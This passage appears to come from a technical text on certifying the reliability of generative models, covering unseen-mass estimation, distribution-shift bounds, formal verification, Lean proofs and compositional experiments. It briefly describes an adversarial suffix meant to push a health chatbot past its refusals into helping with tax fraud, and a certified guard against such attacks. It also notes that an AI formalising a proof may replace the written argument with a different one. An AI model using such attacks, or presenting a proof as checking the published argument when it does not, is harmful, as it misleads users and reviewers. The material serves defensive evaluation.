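A sample can also help us estimate the unseen mass, which is the probability that the generator will produce an output of a type the sample does not contain. In 1953, I. J. Good published an estimator for it that he had developed with Alan Turing. The estimate is the number of types that occur exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size.

Suppose a sample of 10,000 outputs contains 400 types that occur only once. If we set aside one output at random, there is a 4% chance that its type is missing from the other 9,999. The same reasoning applies almost exactly to a new output, so about 4% of future outputs will be of types not in the sample.

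*NOVA* (2026), which applies the estimator to a model's own outputs, puts the estimate's error on the order of 1/√*n*, or about one percentage point for 10,000 outputs. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that no estimator can guarantee an average squared error below 0.25/*n* for every distribution, which corresponds to a typical error of half a percentage point for the same sample size. An estimate of zero therefore does not show that the generator has run out of new types.

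An output of an unseen type can still be valid. If all 10,000 outputs in the example were valid, the overall failure rate is at most about 0.03%. Unseen types account for about 4% of outputs, so even if every failure belonged to one of them, fewer than 1% of their outputs would be invalid (0.03% divided by 4% is 0.75%). We can say this about types nobody has examined because each of the 400 singletons belonged to an unseen type until it was drawn, and all of them were valid.

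The estimated unseen mass also depends on how the tester defines a type. In the worked example with a million possible pictures, almost every combination in a random test of 10,000 would occur only once, so the estimate would be about 99%. If the tester counted pairs of attributes as types instead, it would be practically zero. If a type is an exact string of text, nearly every long output is new, and the estimate is always close to 100%.

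Some recent work adapts the estimator to release decisions. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) also counts conditions that the test covered too few times, since one success in a given condition is weak evidence. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* deals with testers who watch results as they arrive and stop when the results look good enough. The usual guarantees for the Good-Turing estimator assume a sample size fixed in advance, so the paper develops an estimator that remains valid whenever the tester stops. It also notes that ordinary software testing usually aims to cover all inputs and outputs evenly, while testing of AI systems aims to cover what users will ask for.

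### When deployment prompts differ from test prompts

Developers can't randomly sample future prompts. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) discusses the same problem for image recognition. Most test sets are quota samples, in which someone chose the categories and then filled them with whatever pictures were convenient. Unlike a random sample, a quota sample gives no reliable margin of error, however large it is. The paper allows for some exceptions. For example, all the X-rays that a hospital takes in a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital if its X-rays change little from year to year. The closest equivalent for a language model is a random sample of recent conversations, which likewise requires that conversations change little over time.

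Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity was about 0.18 among benchmark prompts but only 0.06 between benchmark prompts and real queries. Applying a benchmark result without failures to ordinary users therefore requires further argument. The benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, which this comparison didn't test because the queries came from ordinary use.

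One such argument rests on a limit to how much more common any prompt can become in deployment. Let *T*(*x*) be the probability of prompt *x* in the test and *D*(*x*) its probability in deployment, and suppose *D*(*x*) is never more than *w* times *T*(*x*). The failure rate in deployment is the sum of *D*(*x*) times the chance of failure on *x*. Each term is at most *w* times the matching term for the test, so the failure rate in deployment is at most *w* times the rate in the test, and the bound becomes 3*w*/*n*. If no prompt becomes more than ten times as common, certifying a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes 30,000 clean outputs instead of 3,000.

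The limit *w* has to hold for every prompt on which the generator might fail, and nobody can confirm that from a sample. In the earlier worked example, a fashion raised one picture's share of requests from one in a million to 2%, so *w* was 20,000. Multiplying the certified limit of one in 1,000 by 20,000 gives 20, which is useless as a limit on a probability. If the test could never draw a particular prompt, no finite *w* exists, so the bound does not apply and the generator might fail on that prompt every time.

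Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, instead use the overall difference between the two distributions, measured by the Hellinger distance *H*, where *H*² is 1 minus the sum of √(*T*(*x*) × *D*(*x*)) over all prompts. *H* is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no prompts in common. The method needs no information about the model's internal structure, only independent test results and a limit on how bad a single result can be. Weber and colleagues applied it to classifiers as large as EfficientNet-B7, an image-recognition network, but the mathematics also covers a generator whose outputs pass or fail.

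For pass-or-fail results, let *e* be the failure rate on test prompts and let *h* = *H*²(2 − *H*²). The certificate then limits the failure rate in deployment to

*e* + 2(1 − *H*²)√(*h* × *e*(1 − *e*)) + *h*(1 − 2*e*).

The formula holds for any shift up to the point where the limit reaches 100%. Even if *e* is zero, the limit is *h*, which is about 2% for a Hellinger distance of 0.1. At that distance, 2% of deployment prompts could be of a kind that the test could never draw, and the generator might fail on all of them. The fashion in the worked example also has a distance of about 0.1. With a certified failure rate of one in 1,000, the limit is about 3%, reasonably close to the actual 2%.

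Weber and colleagues' own finite-sample version uses general-purpose inequalities for the average and the variance. For a sample without failures, setting *e* to 3/*n* gives a tighter result. The table compares the limits for three sample sizes.

| Clean outputs | Same prompts | No prompt more than 10 times as common | Hellinger distance up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
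| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 2.04% |

More testing keeps lowering the limit if no prompt becomes more than ten times as common. With the Hellinger certificate, more testing soon stops helping, because the limit cannot fall below 1.99%. The distance is also hard to establish. Weber and colleagues point out that any continuous distribution has a distance of 1 from any finite sample, so testers can't measure the distance just by comparing two sets of prompts. The distance of 0.1 has to come from an assumption about how users will behave.

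Conformal prediction is another popular way to attach a guarantee to a black-box model. It produces a set of answers that contains an acceptable one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The developer takes, say, 999 examples with known answers and scores how badly the model did on each. The 950th-lowest score becomes the cutoff, and the set for each new prompt includes every answer that scores no higher. The new example's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the cutoff.

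That argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 examples is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Exchangeability generally fails if the developer picked the 999 examples for their difficulty, or if users have moved on to new topics. The guarantee is also an average over prompts, so the sets may be reliable for common requests and nearly always wrong for a rare kind of request.

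Conformal prediction is harder to apply to generative models, because the acceptable answer may be one that the model hasn't produced yet. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) therefore links the method to the unseen mass, which is the total probability of the answers not yet sampled, and estimates how quickly it falls as sampling continues. In simulations with 100 possible answers, the Good–Turing estimator closely followed the true unseen mass. Such estimates help in deciding how many answers to draw for a prompt, but the prompts still have to be exchangeable.

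### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

The same arithmetic applies to aircraft software. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that tests can't establish the reliability such systems need. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years.

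Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could predict reliability from the failures they had already fixed. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a trend to these figures and found that the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs per second, finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

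Redundancy does not shorten the testing needed, because separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. Suppose three programs each fail on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority. If the failures are independent, two programs fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testers would have to measure shared failures directly to establish that they are rare enough, which takes as long as testing the whole system. The same problem arises when combining checks on a generator. Two grading models that each miss 1% of failures will together miss 0.01% if their errors are independent, but 1% if they miss the same ones.

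Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also concluded that testing cannot confirm such reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

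The amount of failure-free testing needed depends on how low the failure rate has to be. Goldman and Tsotsos list the limits that various industries set. For safety equipment that operates only occasionally, the strictest level in IEC 61508 allows one failure in 10,000 uses, which 30,000 independent tests without a failure could support. For road vehicles, they give a limit of one failure in 100 million driving hours, which would take 300 million hours without a failure to support.

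Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing is feasible for systems that receive few inputs and run much faster in tests than in use. Generators have some of this advantage, because developers can run many copies in parallel. Judging the outputs is harder than generating them. Certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes 3 billion outputs without a failure, and a person who judged one every minute without a break would need about 5,700 years. A grading model could finish far sooner, but at such low failure rates its own errors would matter more than the sample size. Some methods try to estimate rates below 1/*n* by extrapolating from less extreme results, and proofs about a system can sometimes cover every prompt. Both rely on assumptions that plain sampling does not need.

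Skilled attackers can also learn more from each attempt than a fixed set of prompts allows. Kaur gives a hypothetical procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If two independent campaigns both fail to break a model, that result is 81 times more likely for a safe model than for an unsafe one. An expert who makes 100 attempts, adjusting each to the last reply, has still run only one campaign. Testers also need to know how often the procedure succeeds against models with a known fault, which Kaur finds laboratories almost never report. Even when they know this rate, the result is evidence about whether the model has a particular fault and does not bound the failure rate for ordinary users.

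### Why patching and retesting voids the bound

When a test finds failures, developers want to fix them and run the test again. Suppose a generator fails on one prompt in 2,000, and the failures are spread over a huge number of unrelated prompts. A test of 10,000 prompts finds five failures. The developers add a rule for each one and rerun the same test, which now finds none. The 3/*n* formula would give a limit of 0.03%, but the true failure rate is still about 0.05%, because almost all the faulty prompts were outside the test.

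The derivation assumed that a bad generator would probably fail the test. Once the developers have changed the generator to pass these prompts, it will pass whether or not it fails elsewhere. The old prompts remain useful for checking that the repairs worked, but a new bound requires a new random sample. Without one, the developers can still report that the unpatched generator failed on 5 of 10,000 prompts, which gives an upper limit of about 0.11% on its failure rate at 95% confidence.

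Even with fresh samples, a bad generator can pass by chance if developers keep trying until one sample comes back clean. Each test gives a generator at the limit a 5% chance of passing. If the developers try 20 versions at the limit, each with a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. They can correct for this by setting the maximum number of attempts in advance and dividing the 5% among them. For 20 attempts, the limit becomes about 6/*n*, so twice as many outputs per test are enough to restore the original guarantee.

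Reusing the same prompts is safe only if the developers fix the list of candidate generators before seeing any results. For *k* candidates, the limit is then (3 + ln *k*)/*n*, or again about 6/*n* for 20 candidates. Developers who design each version in response to the last test cannot fix this list in advance. They may also reuse the prompts unintentionally, for example if the prompts end up in the next model's training data.

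## Proofs about a particular system or a particular output

A proof can cover outputs that nobody has seen because it is based on the rules that produce them rather than on sampled outputs. For example, if a developer sets the probability of every token containing a non-digit character to zero, every output will consist only of digits, whatever the prompt or training data.

For such a proof, the developer needs an exact description of the system and an exact statement of the requirement. The requirement is usually harder to write. A rule about digits is easy to state, but it does not guarantee that the number is right when a user asks for the population of France. The proof also stops applying if someone changes the software.

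### Certifying that a chatbot stays on topic

In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) limit how often a language model can give an off-topic response, even when a user tries to provoke one. In their example, a user asks a health chatbot for help with tax fraud and adds a string of symbols meant to get past its refusals. Attackers keep finding new strings, so passing a test on known ones doesn't show how the chatbot will respond to the next.

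The VALID method pairs a capable general model, *L*, with a much smaller guide model, *G*, which learns only from text about the permitted subject. For medical questions, *L* was Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and *G* had 184 million parameters. *G* learned first from about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs in PubMedQA, a collection based on medical research papers, and then from *L*'s answers to PubMedQA questions. *G* never receives the user's prompt and only assigns a probability to the finished response.

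The system handles each prompt *x* as follows:

1. *L* draws a response *y*, which is *N* tokens long.
2. The system calculates *L*(*y*|*x*), the probability that *L* gives to this response after this prompt, and *G*(*y*), the guide's probability for the same response.
3. It accepts the response if *L*(*y*|*x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*), where the developer chooses *k*. A lower *k* is stricter.
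4. Otherwise it draws again, and after *T* failed attempts it declines to answer.

On any one attempt, the system returns a particular response *y* only if *L* proposes it and the rule accepts it. If *L*(*y*|*x*) is above the limit, 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*), the rule always rejects *y*. Otherwise, the chance that *L* proposes *y* is at most the limit. The chance of returning *y* is therefore at most the limit on one attempt, and at most *T* times the limit over *T* attempts. The limit does not depend on the prompt, so the bound holds for every prompt, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

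Emde and colleagues illustrate the rule with two responses to which *L* assigns a probability of 0.1 per token. The guide assigns 0.05 per token to the on-topic response and 0.01 to the off-topic one. If *k* is 2, *L*'s probability for each token may be up to four times the guide's. The system therefore accepts the on-topic response, where the ratio is two, and rejects the off-topic one, where it is ten. An attacker's prompt can get the off-topic response accepted only if it lowers *L*'s probability to 0.04 per token or less. For a ten-token response, the chance that *L* generates it is then at most about one in 100 trillion.

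Here the prompts can change in any way, whereas the previous section's certificates for changing prompts required a limit on how far the deployment distribution could move.

The drawback is that the system refuses some good answers. When Emde and colleagues set *k* so that the rule wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic test responses, 95% of the off-topic ones had a bound below one in 10 billion. This held for all three subjects they tried: Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. To bring the bound down to one in 100,000 for every off-topic response in the medical test set, they had to reject 15% of the on-topic responses.

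They also measured how much the rule lowered the score on the PubMedQA benchmark, where Llama-3-8B alone scored 73.4%. They counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right answer and the rule accepted the correct answer written out in full. The score fell to 66.7% with a bound of one in 100,000, and to 47.7% with a bound of one in 10 billion. At a looser setting, without such a strict guarantee, the same rule caught 99% of the off-topic medical responses and wrongly rejected only 1% of the on-topic ones.

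The bound applies to each forbidden response separately. Emde and colleagues suggest a bound of about one in a billion for a service that receives ten requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year. At about 315 million requests a year, that bound is adequate if only one specific response is forbidden, but with a list of 1,000 it would allow up to 315 forbidden responses a year. A harmful answer can usually be worded in countless ways, and they acknowledge that adding up the bounds for all of them is not practical. Instead, they take the largest bound in a finite test set. The theorem covers every prompt, but the figure of one in 100,000 covers only the forbidden responses in that set.

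The certificate gives little protection within the permitted subject. Because the guide does not use the prompt, a good response to one question may pass as an answer to another. Emde and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which may be the right answer when someone asks a tax chatbot how often a tax report is due, but is terrible advice on how often to shower. They also expect the guide will often fail to distinguish a sentence from its opposite. A health chatbot could therefore have a valid certificate and still recommend a dangerous dose.

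The guide tends to give a low probability to text unlike its training data, including a correct answer that combines medical facts in a new way. If *L* gives that answer a high probability, the system is likely to reject it. This kind of certificate therefore keeps a generator close to familiar outputs and does not validate unfamiliar ones.

### Verifying networks on unfamiliar inputs

VALID needs only the probabilities that its two models calculate, so it works with a model of 8 billion parameters. Formal verification of a neural network instead examines the calculations inside the network. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a description of bad outputs. It either finds an input in the range that leads to a bad output, or proves that there isn't one. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues,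 2024) gives the example of a toy network whose output should stay below 25 for all non-negative inputs. The inputs 2 and 1 give 14, which is within the limit, but a verifier would find that 1 and 3 give 26.

A verifier can cover infinitely many inputs because many networks consist of units that return zero if their total input is negative and return the total otherwise. Once we fix which units return zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check over a range of inputs. The verifier works through the possible patterns of zero and non-zero units and rules out as many as it can at once.

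People often can't describe in advance what a bad output would be for an unfamiliar input, so Amir and colleagues look for agreement between networks instead. They train several networks on the same data, changing only random factors such as the starting weights. They assume that networks which have learned the right rule will agree everywhere, while the others will go wrong in different ways. They call this the "Karenina hypothesis", after the opening line of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families.

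For each pair of networks, the verifier runs a binary search for the largest disagreement anywhere in the range. Suppose two outputs can differ by at most 16. The verifier first looks for an input on which they differ by at least 8. If it proves that there is none, it tries 4, and if it finds one there, it tries 6. If it proves that no input gives a difference of at least 6, the largest disagreement is between 4 and 6, and more queries narrow it down. A network's score is its average disagreement with the others. Amir and colleagues discard the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculate, and repeat until the remaining scores are similar. Ten networks would form 45 pairs, each needing several queries.

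Amir and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. Two were standard control problems, in which a network balances a pole on a moving cart or drives a car out of a valley. In the third, a network called Aurora, which was trained only on synthetic data, controls how fast a computer sends data over the Internet. The fourth was arithmetic with numbers outside the training range. They report that the networks they selected generalised well on all four, and that verification was better at choosing networks than gradient-based search and methods that estimate a model's uncertainty.

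A random sample will probably miss a disagreement that occurs on very few inputs, like the single faulty picture in the earlier worked example. A gradient search can also miss the largest disagreement, because it repeatedly adjusts an input in the direction that increases the disagreement and can stop at a small peak while a larger one exists elsewhere. Either method can show that two networks differ by at least some amount, but only a proof can show that they never differ by more. An unreliable network may therefore look consistent under sampling or gradient search and be kept during selection.

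The verifier proves only that the networks agree, and they could still all be wrong. In Sethi and colleagues' experiment with arrows, the hypothesis looks plausible, because the copies that stayed accurate outside the training range must have roughly agreed with each other. But in their experiment with circles, every copy failed at radius 27 and above, and selecting for agreement doesn't help if all the copies draw the same wrong circle.

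Network size is another obstacle. To compare two networks, Amir and colleagues join them into one about twice as large, and each additional unit can double the number of patterns. Fifty units allow up to 2^50 patterns, about a quadrillion. By the mid-2020s, general-purpose verifiers could handle some image-recognition networks with millions of parameters, though mostly for tiny changes to a given picture. Llama-3-8B is about a thousand times larger than those networks. It is also hard to define "all medical questions" as a mathematical range of inputs.

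### Checking one proof at a time

A developer can require a proof with every output instead of proving something about the generator. This works best in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which an author can write a theorem and its proof in full detail. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from fixed rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on the generator's training data, so it works equally well for a proof unlike any in that data. If Lean accepts a proof, that is excellent evidence that the formal theorem is true. A rejection is much weaker evidence that the theorem is false, because even a small gap in the proof of a true theorem can cause one.

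A developer who releases only the outputs the checker accepts can also make a form of the universal claim, because every output the system releases has a valid formal proof. The generator's failure rate then affects only how much work the system wastes.

OpenAI did not apply this rule to the 722 mathematics manuscripts it released on October 6, 2026. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI provided Lean versions of many of the proofs and promised more. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

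That share varied between fields. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, found a Lean proof in only one of the 30 manuscripts he looked at related to number theory, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. A faithful Lean version of the faulty argument would have failed at the step with the wrong sign.

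Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this counts only the errors that someone found within a day. We also can't infer how reliable the other results are from the formalised ones. A flawed proof can't be formalised until someone repairs it, so errors become more concentrated among the unformalised results as correct proofs are formalised. Experts could estimate the error rate by carefully checking a random sample of the unformalised manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

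### The gap between the formal statement and the intended one

Lean checks a proof against a statement written in Lean, but someone still has to judge whether that statement means what its author intended. Small conventions can change the meaning. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so one can easily prove that the difference between two natural numbers is never negative, even though 3 − 5 is −2 in ordinary arithmetic. A theorem can also be true but empty, for example if its conditions contradict each other and nothing can meet them. Readers should also check that the proof adds no assumptions and doesn't use "sorry", Lean's keyword for a step left unproved.

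A correct formal theorem doesn't guarantee that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two ways of using AI to translate mathematics into Lean. In the easier one, the theorem is already correct in Lean and the AI only has to produce a proof that Lean accepts, so it may replace a faulty written argument with a different one that works. In the harder one, the AI has to translate a whole text faithfully, including its definitions and arguments. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether any given program will halt, though this doesn't stop a person from confirming that a particular translation is faithful.

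In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that smooth flows can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether they can. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took 17 hours to formalise and verify the argument. Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks that the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem may therefore be true even though Lean has not checked the proof in the paper, which is the one mathematicians will read and build on.

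People can also disagree about which theorem they wanted, and Lean can't settle that by checking a proof. In OpenAI's result, a smooth external force acts on the fluid, and The Next Web leaves it to mathematicians to decide whether this meets the terms of the prize. The Clay Institute's official description allows such a force in statements C and D, the two that OpenAI says it has proved. A breakdown without any force would be a different result, and arguably a more interesting one.

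### Guaranteed safe AI and the physical world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose using proofs for AI systems that act in the physical world. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is accurate. Proofs are most attractive where failures would be catastrophic, because testing can't establish very low failure rates in a reasonable time, as Butler and Finelli argued for aircraft software. A proof also covers untested situations, and other people can check it without trusting whoever wrote it.

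For example, suppose a generator proposes dosing plans for a drug. The world model assumes that the body clears at least 10% of the remaining drug every hour, and the specification requires that the amount in the body never exceed 50 mg. One plan gives 5 mg an hour. After each dose, the amount is at most 0.9 times the previous amount plus 5 mg. If the amount starts at zero, it can approach 50 mg but never exceed it, because 0.9 × 50 + 5 = 50. This proof holds for any length of treatment. The theorem is still true, but doesn't apply, when a patient with failing kidneys clears only 5% an hour. In that patient, the amount would rise towards 100 mg.

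The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can prove a world model is accurate, because its accuracy depends on evidence about the world. This is a bigger problem for broad requirements than for narrow ones. Doctors can measure how fast a patient clears a drug, but nobody has equations for how a piece of text will affect everyone who reads it. "Causes no serious harm" also has no agreed mathematical definition. A powerful system that searches for plans satisfying a flawed specification may also find the cases where the specification is wrong.

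Supporters can reply that the guarantee is explicitly relative to the world model, and that the model can be built on cautious assumptions. If the assumption is that patients clear at least 4% of the drug an hour, the same 50 mg limit allows a dose of 2 mg an hour. This dose protects the patient with failing kidneys, but a patient who clears 10% an hour would never have more than 20 mg in their body, which may be too little to work. As with the medical chatbot, the stronger guarantee rules out some useful outputs. Doctors can also check the assumption during treatment by measuring the drug in the patient's blood, and stop the pump if the drug clears too slowly. That helps only if the problem develops slowly enough for someone to intervene.

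AI is also making formal proofs easier to write, as the 17-hour Navier–Stokes formalisation suggests. This weakens the older objection that proofs take too much expert labour, but people still have to decide what the proofs should establish.

Testing also relies on assumptions about the world, but a proof requires developers to write them down, so others can test them. Suppose doctors measure clearance in 3,000 randomly chosen patients, and all of them clear at least 4% of the drug an hour. With 95% confidence, at most one patient in 1,000 falls below that level. The proof is only as certain as the evidence for its world model, so the guarantee for the whole system is again a claim about a rate. But the same measurements support every dosing plan that the verifier accepts under that model, including plans unlike any in the training data.

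## Experiments with combinations held out of training

Researchers can measure how well a generator handles new combinations by training it on some combinations and then requesting others. They control the training data, so they know exactly which outputs are new. Most of these experiments use simple pictures that a program can score. Generators that do equally well on their training data often differ greatly on new combinations. The way diffusion models produce new outputs explains part of this difference.

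### Why a perfect fit would only copy

A diffusion model learns the score, the direction in which to change a noisy picture's pixels to make the picture more probable. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) starts from an exact formula for the best possible score on a finite training set. For each training picture, the formula gives the probability that the noisy picture came from it. The score then points from the noisy picture towards the average of the training pictures, weighted by these probabilities.

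If a noisy picture is slightly closer to a training picture of a cat than to any other training picture, the first step moves it towards the cat. This raises the cat's probability, so the next step moves it closer still, and the process ends with an exact copy of that training picture. A model that fitted its training data perfectly could therefore never produce anything new. This is consistent with Majhi and Bagchi's experiments, in which models trained on only 100 pictures produced near-copies.

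Kamb and Ganguli attribute novelty to two restrictions that stop convolutional networks from reaching the perfect fit. These networks apply the same small filters everywhere in a picture. The first restriction, locality, means that the score at a pixel depends only on nearby pixels. The second, equivariance, means that shifting the picture shifts the score by the same amount, so the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears.

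They then derived the best possible score under these restrictions. Equivariance alone produces only shifted copies of training pictures. With locality alone, separate parts of a picture can converge on patches from different training pictures. With both restrictions, a patch can also appear where it never did in training, and the result is a mosaic in which each pixel takes the colour at the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

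Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and uses patches of 3 by 3 pixels. A picture is consistent if every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide are consistent, because at least six of the nine pixels in any patch match the one in the centre. Dividing a picture 32 pixels wide into 16 two-pixel columns and colouring each one black or white therefore gives 65,536 consistent pictures. The training pictures fit two different requirements that a developer might have. All 65,536 pictures are valid if the developer wants any black-and-white pattern, but only two are valid if the developer wants a single uniform colour.

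To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared each resulting pair of pictures. They used four sets of small images showing digits, clothing, faces and everyday objects. The median *r*², where 1 is a perfect match, was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and the dataset. They fitted only the patch size at each stage of generation to the trained networks. This is strong evidence that such networks produce mosaics.

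The evidence is weaker for networks with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. Most large image generators use it. For one network with attention, the median *r*² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that copies whole training pictures.

The theory also explains some invalid outputs. Late in generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so two distant parts of a picture can each become a trouser leg even when a third leg already exists. Both the trained networks and the formula produced trousers with three legs and shirts with three arms. These garments are wrong as a whole even though every patch looks right, which is the same fault as in the trigram model's nonsense sentence about interest rates and Mexico.

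### Same training data, different limits

Users usually ask for particular things in particular places, and patch mosaics alone don't explain how a generator combines such requests. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) studied this with CLEVR, a program that draws scenes of simple coloured objects. Three models had the same network design and the same 1.5 million training pictures, each with one to three objects. They differed only in how they received the objects' locations. Bradley then requested more objects than any training picture contained.

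| How the model receives locations | Most objects after training on 1 to 3 | Most objects after training on 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid marking every object | 7 | 10 |
| Grid marking one object chosen at random | 2 | 3 |
| List of every object's coordinates | 3 | 6 |
| Grid marking one object, locality enforced | 9 | 10 |
| List of coordinates, locality enforced | 9 | not tested |

The model with only one marked object unsurprisingly did badly, because it never received more than one location at a time in training. The comparison between the full grid and the list is more informative. Both contain every location, and both models could draw one, two or three objects, but one still worked with up to seven objects while the other failed at four. A developer who had tested only one to three objects would have had no reason to prefer either model.

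The test behind these limits was lenient. A model reached a given number if, for that number of objects and every smaller one, it drew the scene correctly at least half the time and missed no more than two objects 90% of the time. The model that reached seven might still get nearly half of its seven-object scenes wrong. The limit of 10 may be too low, because Bradley's counting program could not recognise more than 10 objects.

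Bradley attributes the difference to what she calls local conditional scores. In a model with such scores, the change at each pixel depends on only a few other pixels and a few of the user's requests. For a pixel in the lower left corner, for example, only the locations requested near that corner matter.

The mathematics is fairly simple. Suppose each requested object affects only its own region of the picture. Let *x*₁ be the pixels in the region that request *c*₁ controls, and so on, and let *x*₀ be the rest of the picture. The probability of the whole picture is then a product:

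*p*(*x* | *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ) = *p*(*x*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *c*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₖ | *c*ₖ).

The score is the derivative of the logarithm of this probability, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. For a pixel in the first region, every term except log *p*(*x*₁ | *c*₁) is constant, so the score depends only on *x*₁ and *c*₁. Bradley also proves the converse, that if the scores have this structure, the probability splits into independent regions. A model that has learned such scores can draw nine objects by applying what it learned about one object in nine places.

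Bradley's measurements on the trained models fit this explanation. Early in generation, when a picture is mostly noise and its layout is forming, the full-grid model's score at each pixel responded mainly to requests near that pixel. The scores of the two less successful models responded to distant requests or did not respond at all.

A correlation like this could have another cause, so Bradley also rebuilt the network to enforce local dependence, without changing the training data or how the model received locations. The limit rose from two objects to nine for the grid with one marked object, and from three to nine for the list. Even after training only on single-object pictures, a local model could draw five objects, although some merged.

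Large generators are harder to explain. Bradley asked SDXL, a popular image generator, for a horse in the centre with a dog to its left and a cat to its right. Each word influenced all parts of the picture nearly equally, and SDXL rarely put all three animals in the right places. Concepts of different kinds, such as animals and art styles, were somewhat better separated inside the network, but Bradley calls this evidence only suggestive. A developer with access to a model's internals could measure local dependence as an extra check before release, but the CLEVR results don't show how well this would predict failures in a large generator.

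### Requirements that span the whole output

Local dependence works well for objects that have little effect on each other, but it causes failures when a requirement ties distant parts of an output together. *Infinite Worlds from One Example* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) studies this in game map generators, which have to produce any part of an endless world on demand. A designer supplies one small example, and a map is valid if every 3-by-3 window in it also occurs in the example. The validity oracle is therefore a simple program that is always right.

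One example is a brick wall. In the example picture, no mortar line ends or steps up within any window, so a row that is mortar in one place has to be mortar along its whole length. A local generator fills each cell using only the random numbers within some distance *r*. Two cells far enough apart in the same row share no random numbers, so the generator chooses their row types independently. If the choices differ, there must be an invalid window between them.

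This gives a lower limit on the failure rate of a generator that reproduces the example's mix of windows. The share of invalid windows is at least κ/(2*r* + 4), where κ is 1 minus the share of the most common row type in the example. For a wall with four equally common row types, κ is 0.75, so at least 1.1% of windows are invalid when *r* is 32, and at least 0.12% when *r* is 300.

A larger distance lowers the failure rate but never to zero. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi prove that no generator of this kind, however far each cell reaches, can match the example's statistics and avoid all invalid windows. The theorem also covers convolutional diffusion models that run on an unbounded canvas with independent noise at every pixel. The universal claim is therefore false for all these generators, whatever their training data. A generator can avoid this result by giving every row the same type,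 which sacrifices variety, or by sharing random numbers across whole rows.

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also wrote a program that searches an example for requirements that span any distance. It found such a requirement in 13 of 52 public examples. On those 13, a small learned network with independent random numbers always left more than one invalid window in 1,000, even after another program tried to repair the map. For 12 of the examples, the search also identified what information the generator needed, such as the type of each row. With that information, the network met the one-in-1,000 standard on 10 of the 12, and a diffusion model met it on eight.

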